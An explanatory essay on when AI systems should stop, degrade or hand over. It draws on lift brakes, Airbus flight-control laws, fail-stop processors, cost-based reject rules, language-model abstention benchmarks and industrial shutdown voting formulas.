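# When an AI system should stop instead of running in a degraded state

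## What it means for a system to stop or to degrade

When a machine has a broken part, a bad input or a task beyond its design, it can stop or keep working in a weaker form. Engineers have long faced this choice with lifts, aircraft and chemical plants. It now also applies to AI systems such as chatbots, driverless cars and agents (AI models that carry out long tasks with software tools).

A lift stops when it loses power. In a common design, an electromagnet holds the brake open against springs, which close it whenever the current fails. Technical Safety BC's *Driving Machine Brake*, a guide from British Columbia's safety regulator, includes a test in which the mechanic removes power from the machine and confirms that the car slows down from its rated speed. *Understanding the Requirements of the New EN-81 Standards* quotes the European rule for the device that catches a car moving when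 it should not. The device must work without help from the parts that normally slow and hold the car, unless those parts have built-in redundancy and their operation is monitored. A sensor on the brake can do this monitoring. If the sensor fails, the controller can no longer confirm that the brake works, so it stops the lift even though the brake may be fine.

An airliner has to keep flying even after a fault. On an Airbus A330, computers turn the pilot's stick movements into movements of the control surfaces and keep the aircraft within limits of speed, bank and pitch. According to *Flight Control Laws*, an entry in the online aviation safety reference SKYbrary, a fault in a single source of air data is enough to move the computers from Normal Law to Alternate Law 1. The aircraft then loses automatic protection against stalling and extreme pitch but keeps its limits on bank angle and structural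 load. Further faults remove more protections, down to Direct Law, in which the control surfaces follow the stick directly.

The two designs differ because passengers in a halted lift can wait for a mechanic, while passengers in an aircraft without working controls die. Most AI systems fall between these cases. The following sections cover, in order, how the consequences of stopping compare with those of continuing, what should trigger a stop, which state to stop in, what a reduced mode should keep running, how people bypass or exploit the trigger, and who bears the consequences while the system is off.

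### Four responses to a fault

Everyday speech runs together three things that Avižienis, Laprie and colleagues, in *Basic Concepts and Taxonomy of Dependable and Secure Computing* (2004), keep apart. A fault is a cause, such as a cracked sensor. An error is the wrong internal state that follows, such as a false airspeed in memory. A failure is the event in which the service itself goes wrong. Many errors never get that far, because the system overwrites the bad value or never needs it. A designer therefore has some room between the fault and the failure, and can use it for one of four responses:

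- Carry on. The system runs as before, because the fault is harmless, because a spare has taken over, or because nobody has noticed.
- Reduced mode. The system keeps running in a defined state with fewer functions, less capacity or a weaker component. Graceful degradation means designing a system so that a fault leads here instead of ending the service.
- Handover. The system passes the task to a person or to another system. Whatever does the work afterwards is the fallback.
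- Stop. The system ceases its function altogether, whether it does so itself or something else makes it.

Real designs combine a reduced mode with a handover. Some of the faults that put an Airbus into Alternate Law, a reduced flight-control mode, also disconnect the autopilot, so the crew has to take over at the same time.

Designs for AI agents distinguish more responses. In *The Agent Operating System (AOS)*, Sharma and Shah (2026) propose an architecture for multi-agent systems that chooses one of six actions based on the evidence about a piece of work: proceed, proceed with a warning, retry, use a fallback, escalate or terminate. The first three continue the work. Escalation to a human is a handover, and a fallback is a handover if the substitute is outside the system or a reduced mode if it is inside. Because Sharma and Shah consider a model's own probability for its answer an insufficient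 measure of confidence, they would also count the quality and freshness of the data, the model's calibration (whether it is right as often as its probabilities imply) and the results of checks. Their draft leaves the rule for combining these to a later document, so it gives no thresholds between the six actions.

### Fail-safe, fail-operational and the safe state

The safe state is the condition in which a stopped system does least harm. The safe state of a gas burner is off, and that of a train is standing still. A railway can stop its trains at almost any time. But switching off a self-driving car in traffic does not put it in a safe state, so Schmid (2021) concludes that highly automated driving needs systems that keep working after a fault.

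A fail-safe system, such as the lift, goes to its safe state after a fault. A fail-operational system, such as the A330's flight control, continues to perform an essential function after a fault.

Avižienis and colleagues define fail-safe differently, by comparing the harm a failure does with the benefit the service brings when it works. A failure is minor if the two are similar in size, and catastrophic if the harm is orders of magnitude larger. A system is fail-safe if its failures are, to an acceptable extent, all minor. Both definitions give the same result for the lift. Their definition is more useful when every available state does some harm, as when a hospital depends on the system, because it does not assume there is a harmless state to stop in.

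Which property a system needs depends on what people rely on it for, and that can change while the technology stays much the same. Traverse, Lacaze and Souyris describe such a change at their own company in *Airbus Fly-by-Wire* (2006). On the A310 of the early 1980s, digital computers moved only the slats, flaps and spoilers. A runaway surface could destroy the aircraft, but losing the function only gave the crew more work, so a computer could shut down when its output was in doubt. On the A320, which entered service in 1988, computers controlled all the surfaces, and Airbus had to design the system to be available under all circumstances. The property an AI model needs can likewise change, with no change to its software, if a firm that used the model to draft letters starts using it to sort emergency calls.

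### Parts that halt, and parts that give wrong answers

An aircraft's flight control keeps working partly because its individual computers stop when they detect a fault. According to Traverse and colleagues, each Airbus flight control computer has a command channel that performs the computer's task and a monitoring channel, with different software, that checks the command channel. When their results diverge significantly, the channel that detects the difference cuts the computer's links to the outside, and a standby computer takes over almost instantly. On the A340-600, four computers can control pitch and one is enough. Three would meet the safety objectives, but Airbus added the fourth so that the aircraft can still take off with one computer broken.

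*Fail-Stop Processors* (Schlichting and Schneider, 1983) describes a fail-stop processor as one that halts automatically in response to any internal failure, before the effects of the failure become visible. *Byzantine Generals in Action* (Schneider, 1984) lists three properties of such a processor: it halts instead of passing on a wrong result, other processors can detect that it has halted, and part of its storage survives the failure in a form that they can read.

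If processors halt when they fail, a job that needs N processors and must survive f failures takes N + f of them. When one halts, the others detect it, read its saved work and divide that work among themselves. A processor that keeps running and gives wrong answers is much worse, because the others may act on its corrupted data before anyone knows which processor is faulty.

Real processors do not behave this way, so Schneider showed how to approximate it. To survive k failures, k + 1 processors run the same program and 2k + 1 others each hold a copy of the stored data. The storage processors accept a new value only if all k + 1 program processors send the identical request. If the requests differ, they record a failure and order a halt. For k = 1, two processors run the program and three hold its data, in place of a single machine, although several such groups can share the storage processors.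 The result is still only an approximation, because enough failures could disable all the error detection in any finite set of hardware. Kalayappan and Sarangi (2013) note that early designers assumed fail-stop behaviour, but that faults have since grown "far more insidious", such as passing errors caused by cosmic rays in a chip that otherwise works. IBM responded by building a spare pipeline into its mainframe processors to run the computation a second time.

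A large language model is far from fail-stop. Unless its developers have trained it to hold back, it produces an answer to almost any input, including inputs it cannot handle, and nothing in ordinary text generation compares that answer with a second, independent one. Running two copies and comparing them would catch a broken chip but not a mistake in the model. Schneider's argument holds only if processors fail independently, and two copies of one model tend to share their mistakes. This is a common-cause failure, in which one cause disables or spoils several supposedly separate units at once. Airbus guards against it by using two types of computer with different processors and software. Traverse and colleagues report a flight on which an air-conditioning failure overheated both computers of one type, and they credit the difference between the types with keeping the system available. Developers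 of AI systems can likewise compare different models, but models trained on much the same text may still give the same wrong answer.

### Three ways in which an AI system degrades

An AI system can lose capacity, functions or accuracy. When it loses capacity, answers arrive more slowly, users wait in a queue, or the service turns some of them away. When it loses functions, the operator has switched off a tool or a topic, so the model can no longer, for example, search the web, run code or discuss an election. When it loses accuracy, more of its answers are wrong.

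Users generally notice the first two losses because they can see a queue, or an error message where the web search used to be. Lower accuracy is harder to notice because the output still looks normal. A model can give a wrong drug dose as fluently and quickly as a right one. Avižienis and colleagues would call this a content failure, and also an unsignalled failure unless some mechanism detects it and warns the user.

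Checking a few answers does little to show whether a model has degraded. Suppose a model gets 95 percent of a user's questions right, and a fault lowers this to 90 percent, which doubles the number of mistakes. If the user checks twenty answers, the healthy model will have made two or more mistakes about 26 percent of the time, and the degraded model about 61 percent of the time. Two mistakes in twenty are therefore weak evidence of a fault, and few users check that many answers. An operator can detect the fault more reliably by testing the model on a large set of questions with known answers, if the questions resemble the ones users ask.

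A visible loss can also turn into hidden degradation, which is worse output that the user cannot tell from normal output, whether or not anyone intended it. If the web search fails and the model answers from memory instead, the user may get stale facts with no sign that they are stale. If an overloaded service sends requests to a smaller model, responses stay fast but may be less accurate.

Airbus flight computers turn a possible loss of accuracy into a loss of functions, which pilots can see and train for. When the computers lose the sensor data that a protection depends on, they turn off that protection and clearly warn the crew which control law is now in force. To copy this, the operator of an AI system needs a signal that accuracy has dropped, but for most open-ended questions there is no equivalent of a second sensor to check the answer against.

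### Declining a request and ceasing to operate

A chatbot that refuses to explain how to make a bomb is still running as its developer intended. The refusal withholds one answer from one user, whereas a stop takes the service away from all users, including those with harmless requests. Sharma and Shah's "terminate" falls between refusing and stopping because it ends a task that may already have changed files or sent messages, but leaves the platform running.

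In practice, it can be hard to tell whether a system has stopped or degraded, partly because the answer can differ between the user and the provider. If a filter rejects every request from a hospital's software, the hospital has lost its service, even though the provider's figures show a working system.

A stop can come from the system itself, a separate monitor or a person. An AI model may report that it cannot continue, but a fault that makes its answers wrong may also keep it from detecting that they are wrong. A separate monitor, such as a second program that checks the model's actions, avoids this problem to the extent that it is independent of the model. It can act within milliseconds, but it has access only to what its designers connected it to. A person can consider circumstances that nobody foresaw, but must be watching, have a working switch and have permission to use it. Avižienis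 and colleagues reserve the word "shutdown" for an intentional halt by an authorised entity, as distinct from an outage caused by a failure.

### Spurious trips and missed trips

A trip is an automatic stop that occurs when a measured condition crosses a limit. A spurious trip stops the system when there is no danger, as happened to the lift with a good brake and a bad sensor. A missed trip is a failure to stop when there is danger.

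Lowering a detector's limit usually catches more dangerous cases but also stops more harmless ones. When danger is rare, even a good detector can stop more harmless cases than dangerous ones. Suppose one agent task in a thousand is dangerous, and a monitor stops 99 percent of the dangerous tasks and 1 percent of the harmless ones. Out of 100,000 tasks, it stops 99 of the 100 dangerous ones and 999 harmless ones. About ten of every eleven stops are false alarms, which gives operators a reason to switch the monitor off.

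Better information reduces the tradeoff between stopping needlessly and failing to stop when necessary. Industrial plants use voting among several sensors to decide whether to shut down. Similarly, in Schneider's design, a working processor obeys a halt order only if at least k + 1 storage processors send it. The design assumes no more than k failures, so faulty storage processors cannot halt a working processor on their own.

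How many needless shutdowns and missed faults a designer can accept depends on what backup the system has. An Airbus computer can shut itself off on fairly slight evidence of a fault, because a standby takes over and the passengers notice nothing. If all the computers did this at once, the aircraft could crash. An AI service whose users have kept no other way of doing the work is closer to that second situation, so its operator has to treat every needless shutdown as a full interruption of that work.

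## Comparing the cost of stopping with the cost of carrying on

A degraded system does harm through its errors. Stopping it also does harm, because some of the work goes undone and whoever takes over the rest makes mistakes too. The basic rule is to stop the system when the expected harm of running it exceeds the expected harm of stopping it. Expected harm is the severity of each bad outcome multiplied by its probability, summed over all outcomes.

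### The expected-cost rule

To apply the rule, an operator needs six numbers for the same period, such as a day:

- n, the number of cases that arrive
- e, the error rate of the degraded system
- L, the cost of one error
- k, the number of cases the fallback can take
- f, the fallback's error rate
- u, the cost of a case that nobody handles

If a degraded system carries on, the expected loss is n × e × L, where n is the number of cases, e is the system's error rate and L is the average loss per error. If it stops and a fallback with error rate f handles k of those cases, the expected loss is k × f × L from the fallback's errors plus (n − k) × u from the unserved cases, where u is the average loss per unserved case.

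Suppose a hospital uses an AI tool to sort 1,000 cases a day by urgency, and the tool's error rate has risen to 4 percent. Each error causes 50 units of harm on the hospital's own scale. Human staff err 2 percent of the time but can sort only 600 cases a day. The hospital can carry on, stop the tool, or give 600 cases to the staff and leave 400 to the tool.

| Plan | Cost per day | If u = 1 | If u = 3 | If u = 10 |
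|---|---|---|---|---|
| Carry on | 1,000 × 0.04 × 50 | 2,000 | 2,000 | 2,000 |
| Full stop | 600 × 0.02 × 50 + 400u | 1,000 | 1,800 | 4,600 |
| Split | 600 + 400 × 0.04 × 50 | 1,400 | 1,400 | 1,400 |

A full stop is better than the split only when u, the cost of an unserved case, is less than 2 units. Staff handle the same 600 cases under both plans, so the plans differ only in the other 400. Under the split, the tool handles those at an expected cost of 0.04 × 50 = 2 units each, while a full stop leaves them unserved at u each. A hospital that compared the full stop only with carrying on would set the limit at 3.5 units, so for any u between 2 and 3.5 it would switch the tool off when it should have split the work.

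The calculation leaves out the tool's error rate before the fault. A rise from 1 to 4 percent is a reason to investigate, and perhaps to expect a further rise, but the choice to stop or carry on depends only on the losses each would cause from now on.

The cost of an unserved case is usually the hardest number to find, but the hospital only needs to know whether it is above or below 2. If one unserved case in a hundred is an emergency, and missing it costs 500 units, the average is at least 5. The average also rises the longer the system is stopped, since 400 unserved cases a day make a queue of 2,000 after five days. It should include costs to people outside the hospital.

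Stopping and restarting can also have a one-off cost. At u = 1, a full stop saves 400 units a day compared with the split. If restarting the tool costs 3,000 units, stopping is worthwhile only if the fault would otherwise last more than 7.5 days.

### Chow's rule for a single case

The triage calculation treats all cases alike, although the tool's confidence varies from case to case. In papers on character recognition from 1957 and 1970, C. K. Chow worked out when a machine should decline a single case.

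Suppose a right answer costs 0, an error costs 1, and declining to answer costs d. If the most probable answer has probability p, giving it costs 1 − p on average. The system should therefore decline when d < 1 − p, or equivalently when p < 1 − d. *Regression with Cost-based Rejection* (2023) gives a formal version in which d can differ from case to case.

In the triage example, the cost of declining a case depends on whether the staff have room. While they do, declining costs 1 unit, the average cost of their own errors, so d = 1/50 = 0.02 and the tool should decline any case in which it is less than 98 percent sure. Once the staff are full, a declined case goes unserved. If that costs 5 units, d rises to 0.1 and the tool should answer whenever it is more than 90 percent sure. The 2-unit limit for a full stop comes from applying Chow's rule to the average case, in which the tool is right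 with probability 0.96.

The tool does not need an exact probability. *Classification with Rejection Based on Cost-sensitive Classification* (2020) gives the example of d = 0.2, where the tool needs to know only whether the probability is above 0.8, so 0.88 and 0.96 lead to the same decision. When there are two possible answers, the more likely one has a probability of at least one half. *Answer or Abstain* (2026) notes that a machine with known probabilities therefore declines only if d is below one half.

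Chow's simple version assumes that all errors cost the same. *Audit-of-Understanding* (2025) gives the general rule, which is to work out the expected cost of each possible answer and decline if the lowest is at least as high as the cost of declining. Suppose a patient has a 10 percent chance of needing urgent care, missing an urgent case costs 500 units, and a false alarm costs 10. Answering "not urgent" then has an expected cost of 50, and answering "urgent" has an expected cost of 9. If declining costs 5, the tool should decline, even though there is a 90 percent chance that the patient does not need urgent care.

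### Selective prediction and the risk-coverage curve

In selective prediction, a model answers only when its confidence exceeds a threshold. Coverage is the share of cases it answers, and risk is the error rate among those answers. Raising the threshold lowers coverage, and it also lowers risk if the model tends to be less confident when it is wrong. Plotting risk against coverage gives the risk-coverage curve.

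Suppose the triage tool's 40 daily errors lie mostly among the cases it is least sure of:

| Cases the tool keeps | Coverage | Errors among them | Risk |
|---|---|---|---|
| All 1,000 | 100% | 40 | 4.0% |
| The 900 surest | 90% | 20 | 2.2% |
| The 700 surest | 70% | 8 | 1.1% |
| The 400 surest | 40% | 2 | 0.5% |

The hospital can now give the staff the 600 cases with the lowest confidence. The 400 cases left to the tool then cost 100 units instead of 800, which lowers the total from 1,400 to 700. The staff would probably make more errors on these harder cases, but the new split still costs less as long as they get fewer than 4.3 percent of them wrong. If the tool's confidence were unrelated to its errors, the curve would be flat at 4 percent and sorting the cases by confidence would not lower the cost.

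Drawing the curve requires a confidence score on which the operator can set different thresholds. *Performance measures for classification systems with rejection* (2015) points out that a classifier trained to decline some inputs may need retraining for each new point on the curve. A chatbot trained to say "I don't know" has the same limitation, because its answers alone give only one point.

### Where the rule is weakest

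Rare and very large harms can dominate the expected cost without appearing in the records. Suppose one tool decision in 100,000 causes a disaster costing a million units. This adds 10 units to the expected cost of each case, five times what ordinary errors add. At 400 cases a day, the hospital has an 89 percent chance of getting through a month without such a disaster. Even after a month without one, the disaster rate could be as high as one in 4,000 at the usual 95 percent confidence level, which would add 250 units per case. The hospital therefore cannot tell from its own data whether the limit for a full stop is near 2 units or near 250.

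An expected-cost calculation also counts one loss of a million units the same as 20,000 losses of 50. An operator that could not survive the large loss has good reason not to treat them as equal. If the harm is irreversible, acting now removes the chance to decide later with better information. Postponing a case usually keeps that chance open, unless waiting itself does permanent damage, as with an untreated stroke.

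For a single day's choice, only the average of the possible error rates matters, because cost rises in proportion to the rate. Uncertainty about the rate does, however, affect the value of a pause. Suppose an unserved case costs 5 units, and the fault has left the error rate at 4 percent with probability 0.9 and at 40 percent with probability 0.1. The average is 7.6 percent, so the split costs 2,120 a day, compared with 2,600 for a full stop. If engineers could find out which rate applies, the hospital would stop only if it were 40 percent, and its average cost would fall to 1,520 a day. A one-day stop for testing costs 480 more than running the split that day, but the result saves an expected 600 on each later day that the fault would have lasted.

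These calculations apply only once somebody has noticed the fault. Until then, the hospital carries on at a cost of 2,000 units a day instead of 1,400, which wastes 4,200 a week. Regular checks limit that loss. If the healthy error rate was 1 percent, staff could recheck 50 of the tool's cases a day and raise an alarm at eight or more errors in a week. They would miss the rise to 4 percent in about 3 percent of weeks and raise a false alarm in about 3 percent of healthy weeks. Errors that build on one another do more damage the longer they go undiscovered, as when an agent writes a wrong figure into a database it later relies on.

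Chow's rule also depends on calibration. Suppose an unserved case costs 5 units, the threshold is therefore 90 percent, and the tool reports 95 percent confidence on cases it gets right only 85 percent of the time. It answers those cases at an average cost of 7.5 units, when declining would have cost 5. *The Data Replication Method for the Classification with Reject Option* (2010) cites work by Fumera and colleagues, who showed that Chow's rule performs badly when the probability estimates are far off and proposed a separate threshold for each class of answer. An operator can also set the threshold higher than the formula gives, as providers do with some safety classifiers.

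To pick the 600 cases for the staff, the hospital needs only confidence scores in the right order, but to set a threshold for which cases are worth answering at all, it needs the scores to be accurate as probabilities. The operator will normally have measured that accuracy while the system was healthy and its inputs were ordinary, so it may not hold after a fault.

### Whether language models decline when they should

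*AbstentionBench* (Kirichenko, Ibrahim and colleagues, 2025) tested 20 language models on more than 35,000 questions from 20 datasets. The questions that call for declining have no known answer, a false premise, an answer that may be out of date, an answer that depends on opinion, missing context, or an unclear intention. One asks for a dog's dose, giving the prescription in milligrams per kilogram but not the dog's weight. For three mathematics and science datasets, the researchers made questions unanswerable by deleting everything before the final question. A language model judged whether each response counted as declining, and agreed with human labels on 88 percent of a sample.

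The main measure was recall, the share of questions a model declined out of those it should have declined. Recall ranged from nearly perfect on one set of unknowable questions to nearly zero on a medical set with missing patient details. Larger models did barely better than small ones. Models tuned for step-by-step reasoning did worse than the models they came from, by 24 percent on average, although *The Missing "I Don't Know"* (2026) notes that this average covers only two pairs of models. One of the reasoning models, s1.1, got more answers right when allowed to reason for longer, but it declined no more often on one set of unanswerable problems and less often on another. The written reasoning often expressed doubt that was missing from the final answer. *Answering the Unanswerable Is to Err Knowingly* (2025) likewise reports that reasoning models have internal information about whether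 a problem is solvable but fail to decline.

*The Missing "I Don't Know"* blames training that rewards only the final result. If a right answer earns 1 and both a wrong answer and "I don't know" earn 0, guessing has a higher expected reward than declining whenever the guess has any chance of being right. In Chow's terms, such training sets the cost of declining equal to the cost of an error. Different training or instructions can help. In Kirichenko and colleagues' tests, a system prompt describing when to decline improved recall with little loss of precision. *Abstain-R1* (2026) reports that reinforcement learning aimed at unanswerable questions improved declining, including on two benchmarks not used in training.

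A model can still decline often without weighing the costs. *Are LLM Decisions Faithful to Verbal Confidence?* (Wang, Zhou and colleagues, 2026) tested whether models weigh them by stating a penalty for wrong answers in the prompt. A right answer earned 1 point, declining earned 0 and a wrong answer lost λ points. Answering has a higher expected score than declining when the model's confidence is above λ / (1 + λ), which is 50 percent for a penalty of 1, 90 percent for 9 and 99 percent for 100. The models kept answering almost every question as the penalty rose to 100. Telling them to use their own confidence in the decision made almost no difference.

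Wang and colleagues then applied the rule from outside, keeping an answer only if the model's stated confidence cleared the threshold. On Humanity's Last Exam, a set of very hard questions, this raised the adjusted scores of all ten models by 0.31 to 0.69 points per question for penalties of 10 or more. Every score was still below zero, so a program that declined every question would have beaten all ten models. The outside rule corrected the models' failure to act on their stated confidence, but the scores stayed negative because that confidence differed from actual accuracy by 47 to 85 percentage points on average.

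Moon (2026), in *Abstention Is Not Threshold Compliance*, tested the effect of a prompt's wording separately from the effect of the costs it states. In the main study, Moon told 12 versions of small open models, with 3 to 8 billion parameters, to answer only if their probability of being right was above a given threshold. At a threshold of 75 percent, they declined 20 percent of questions on average. Adding one line that limited the reply to an answer or "I abstain" raised this to 91 percent. With that line, raising the threshold from 50 to 90 percent changed the rate by less than one percentage point. Without it, some decisions were inconsistent, such as declining a question at a low threshold and answering it at a higher one. Even when the prompt supplied the probability that an answer was right, the threshold barely affected whether the models answered.

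These models are small, and Moon cites tests by Kalai and colleagues in which four frontier models did decline more often as the threshold rose. But all four scored below a policy of always declining at thresholds of 75 and 90 percent. Moon also tried applying the threshold outside the model, using recalibrated confidence. This method clearly beat the "I abstain" line at a threshold of 50 percent when the confidence was recalibrated on the test questions themselves. It did worse than that line at 75 percent when the confidence was recalibrated on one set of trivia questions and applied to another. An operator faces the same problem when a fault changes the system's inputs.

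Newer and larger models differ widely in how often they decline to answer. In *Arctic Questions, Missing Answers*, Wilcox, Gao and colleagues (2026) gave eight models 194 multiple-choice questions from Arctic research, each with an option to abstain. They asked every question in two forms, one with the right answer and one that replaced it with another wrong answer. When the right answer was present, the models declined between 0 and 63 percent of the time. Removing it raised the rate by only 5 percentage points on average, and the change was statistically significant for just two models.

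Wilcox and colleagues count every decline in the first form as a false abstention. This is too harsh on a model that does not know the answer, because Chow's rule then requires it to decline. The second form gives clearer evidence. The model that declined most, listed as ChatGPT Astra, answered 37 percent of questions when the right answer was there, and the published figures imply that about 92 percent of those answers were right. When the right answer was missing, it still chose a wrong option 26 percent of the time, so its low error rate under normal conditions did not carry over to defective input. No Arctic expert reviewed the questions, so some of the "wrong" options may be right, but that would affect both forms.

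### Guessing rates in autumn 2026

Artificial Analysis, a firm that compares AI models, regularly publishes a measure of their guessing. *AA-Omniscience* (Jackson, Keating and colleagues, 2025) describes the original test, which had 6,000 factual questions on 42 topics in fields such as law, health and software. The models had no search tools and were prompted to answer only if confident. The version in use in autumn 2026 has 3,000 questions, according to the firm's *Intelligence Benchmarking Methodology*.

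Artificial Analysis tests models on questions that all have answers. Its hallucination rate is the share of wrong answers among all responses that were not fully right, which also include partial answers and declines. *Gemini 4 Carbon is the new #1* (October 2026) gives rates of 4 percent for Google's Gemini 4 Argon, 11 percent for Gemini 4 Carbon, and 50 percent for both Anthropic's Claude Opus 5.5 and OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra. *OpenAI has the #2 model in the Intelligence Index* (November 2026) adds 55 percent for GPT-6.2 Sol and 59 percent for GPT-6.2 Astra.

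The rate is not the chance that a given answer is wrong, because that also depends on how much the model knows. For three of the models, the firm's published scores allow an estimate of both, if one ignores partial answers:

| Model | Guessing rate | Right, of all questions | Wrong, of all questions | Wrong, of questions attempted |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Gemini 4 Argon | 4% | 48% | 2% | 4% |
| Gemini 4 Carbon | 11% | 58% | 5% | 7% |
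| Claude Opus 5.5 | 50% | about 65% | about 17% | about 21% |

Carbon, Opus and Argon differ in coverage and risk, and which is best depends on how much harm an error does. The firm's overall score subtracts wrong answers from right ones, so the two have equal weight and answering breaks even at 50 percent confidence. On that score, Carbon gets 54, Opus 48 and Argon 46. Argon comes out ahead of Carbon if a wrong answer does more than about four times as much harm as a right one does good, and Opus comes out ahead of Carbon if a wrong answer does less than about 0.6 times as much.

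Always declining earns 0 on this scale, which would have placed fourth among the 36 models that Jackson and colleagues tested in 2025. The leading models of late 2026 score far above 0, partly because they have more knowledge and partly because they guess less. When OpenAI released GPT-6 Astra in September, Artificial Analysis (2026) found that the guessing rate had fallen from 92 to 51 percent while accuracy had risen only modestly. This suggests that developers can change how readily a model guesses without changing its knowledge much.

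Less guessing can also make a model less useful. In *KGHaluBench* (2026), a test of knowledge about people, places and other entities, two small models, Llama-3.1-8B and Gemma-2-9B, each gave correct descriptions 38.8 percent of the time. Llama declined more often and gave false descriptions in 30 percent of cases, compared with 59 percent for Gemma. Claude Sonnet 4 declined 49 percent of the questions. Whether that is too many depends on u, the loss from an unserved case, which a general benchmark can't measure.

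### What a declined answer reveals about the system

A declined answer is some evidence that the model would have been wrong, but the strength of that evidence depends on the model and the prompt. In Moon's experiment, one line of instructions caused most of the declines. A decline also doesn't show why the model declined. *Two Axes of LLM Abstention* (2026) finds that whether the model is likely to be wrong and whether the question can be answered are separate matters that need different signals. A model may be good at spotting a false premise but poor at noticing that it has misremembered a date.

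The benchmarks described here do not test whether a system can assess its own fitness to keep running, which depends on its error rate over many cases. They give intact models hard or defective questions. A test of self-assessment would instead damage the model, its data or its tools, and measure whether the model declined to answer more often as its errors increased. A model could do well on all these benchmarks and still answer with full confidence after a faulty update.

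Operators can still learn something from the overall rate of declines. If a triage tool that normally declines 5 percent of cases starts declining 20 percent, either its inputs or the tool itself has changed, and staff have reason to test it on cases with known answers. A steady rate is much weaker evidence that the tool is working properly. Wilcox and colleagues removed the right answer from every question in their test, which is about as severe a defect as an input can have, and the average decline rate changed by only 5 percentage points.

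## How industrial safety systems decide to shut a plant down

Refineries, chemical plants and pipelines use a safety instrumented system that is separate from the control system, so they do not depend on the control system to detect its own faults. The safety system measures a few physical quantities, such as pressure or liquid level, and shuts down all or part of the plant when one of them crosses a limit. Engineers can calculate roughly how often such a system will miss a real danger and how often it will shut the plant down unnecessarily. Much of the same arithmetic applies to AI monitors, although some of its assumptions do not hold for them.

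### From the sensor to the safe state

A safety instrumented function protects against one particular hazard. Ye (2020), in *Deriving Spurious Trip Rate Formulae*, uses the example of a pipeline in which a control valve lowers the pressure between a section rated for 139 bar and a section rated for 48 bar. If the control valve fails, the safety function protects the weaker section in four steps:

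1. Three sensors measure the pressure.
2. The logic solver, a dedicated computer, compares the readings with the limit of 48 bar. It orders a shutdown if at least two of the three have reached it.
3. Two shutdown valves, one behind the other in the same pipe, close. Either one is enough to stop the flow. In a function that protects a motor or a heater, a circuit breaker does this job.
4. The pipeline is now in its safe state, with no flow. Operators look for the cause, reset the function and restart.

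The steps must be complete before the pipe bursts, and engineers call the time available the process safety time.

Shutdown valves usually need power or a signal to stay open, so they close if either is lost. *The Law of Stop* (Perez, 2026) describes this as the dominant practice in industry but not a requirement of the standard. The drawback is that a cut cable also stops the plant.

A safe failure, such as a cut cable, trips the safety function or makes a trip more likely. A dangerous failure keeps the function from working when needed. Self-diagnosis reveals some dangerous failures immediately, but a pressure sensor stuck at 40 bar looks like a working sensor while the pressure is steady. This is called a dangerous undetected failure, and it stays hidden until somebody tests the sensor or the pressure rises.

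### Why the shutdown system has its own parts

Lundteigen and Rausand's *Calculation of PFD using RBD* describes a storage tank whose control system regulates how fast it fills. If the control valve opens when it should not, the tank may overflow. The safety function against overfilling therefore has its own level sensor, logic solver and valve.

Suppose the control system overfills the tank once in ten years, and the safety function fails to respond to 1 in 228 such events. If the two fail independently, the tank overflows about once in 2,300 years. But suppose they share a level sensor, and false low readings from it cause one in ten of the control failures. In those cases the controller keeps filling the tank and the safety function does not detect the high level, so the tank overflows about once in 96 years.

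A safety system on separate hardware can still share some weaknesses with the plant's control system. Safety controllers run software, and intruders reached it at a Saudi petrochemical plant in 2017.

### Safety integrity levels

IEC 61508 is the general international standard for electronic safety systems, and IEC 61511 applies its approach to the process industries. Both grade safety functions by safety integrity level, or SIL. They measure a function that has to act less than once a year by its average probability of failure on demand (the chance that it does not work when needed), and a function in frequent or continuous use by its rate of dangerous failures.

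| Level | Probability of failure on demand | Factor by which it reduces risk | Dangerous failures per million hours, in continuous use |
|---|---|---|---|
| SIL 1 | 0.01 to 0.1 | 10 to 100 | 1 to 10 |
| SIL 2 | 0.001 to 0.01 | 100 to 1,000 | 0.1 to 1 |
| SIL 3 | 0.0001 to 0.001 | 1,000 to 10,000 | 0.01 to 0.1 |
| SIL 4 | 0.00001 to 0.0001 | 10,000 to 100,000 | 0.001 to 0.01 |

To choose a level, a company estimates how often the accident would happen without the safety function and compares this with the frequency it will tolerate. If the pressure control fails once in ten years and the company tolerates a burst pipe once in 10,000 years, the function must reduce the risk by a factor of 1,000, the minimum for SIL 3.

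To qualify for a level, a system must have an acceptable calculated probability of failure and also meet the standards' requirements for its structure and for how engineers develop and check it. These additional requirements are needed because design mistakes and software bugs, unlike failures from wear, do not occur at a measurable rate.

IEC 61511 also requires the company to specify a maximum spurious trip rate for each function. Ye writes that safety engineers often ignore this requirement and that neither standard gives a formula for the rate.

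### Voting and the two formulas

In M-out-of-N voting, the safety function trips when at least M of its N sensors signal a trip. With one-out-of-one voting, there is only one sensor, and its signal is enough to stop the plant. With one-out-of-two, a signal from either sensor is enough, and with two-out-of-three, at least two of the three sensors must signal a trip.

In a one-out-of-two arrangement, either sensor can shut the plant down. The system can therefore catch a danger with only one working sensor, but a false alarm from one faulty sensor also causes a shutdown.

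The simplified formulas below follow Lundteigen and Rausand for missed trips and Ye for spurious trips. D is each sensor's rate of dangerous undetected failures, S is its rate of safe failures, T is the time between tests, and R is the time a repair takes.

| Voting | Probability of failure on demand | Spurious trips per hour |
|---|---|---|
| One-out-of-one | D × T / 2 | S |
| One-out-of-two | (D × T)² / 3 | 2 × S |
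| Two-out-of-three | (D × T)² | 6 × S² × R |

If a sensor fails unnoticed at rate D and is tested at intervals of T, the chance that it has failed by time t after the last test is about D × t. This chance grows from zero to D × T between tests, so its average is half of D × T. A one-out-of-two arrangement misses a danger only if both sensors have failed. The probability of that is about (D × t)², which averages (D × T)² / 3. Two-out-of-three voting fails if any two sensors have failed. There are three such pairs, so its average is three times as large, or (D × T)².

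Under two-out-of-three voting, a spurious trip occurs when one sensor fails safe and a second does the same before the first is repaired. If each sensor fails safe at a rate of S and repair takes time R, the first failure happens at a rate of 3 × S, and the probability that one of the other two sensors fails safe during the repair is 2 × S × R. The spurious trip rate is the product of the two, 6 × S² × R.

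These formulas assume identical sensors that fail independently, tests that find every fault, and failure rates low enough that D × T and S × R are far below 1.

### A worked example

Suppose each sensor has one dangerous undetected failure and five safe failures per million hours. Staff test the sensors once a year, or every 8,760 hours, and a repair takes 24 hours.

| Voting | Probability of failure on demand | Dangers missed | Average time between spurious trips |
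|---|---|---|---|
| One-out-of-one | 0.0044 | 1 in 228 | 23 years |
| One-out-of-two | 0.000026 | 1 in 39,000 | 11 years |
| Two-out-of-three | 0.000077 | 1 in 13,000 | 32,000 years |

Adding a second sensor with one-out-of-two voting cuts missed trips by a factor of 171 but doubles spurious trips. Two-out-of-three voting cuts both but requires a third sensor.

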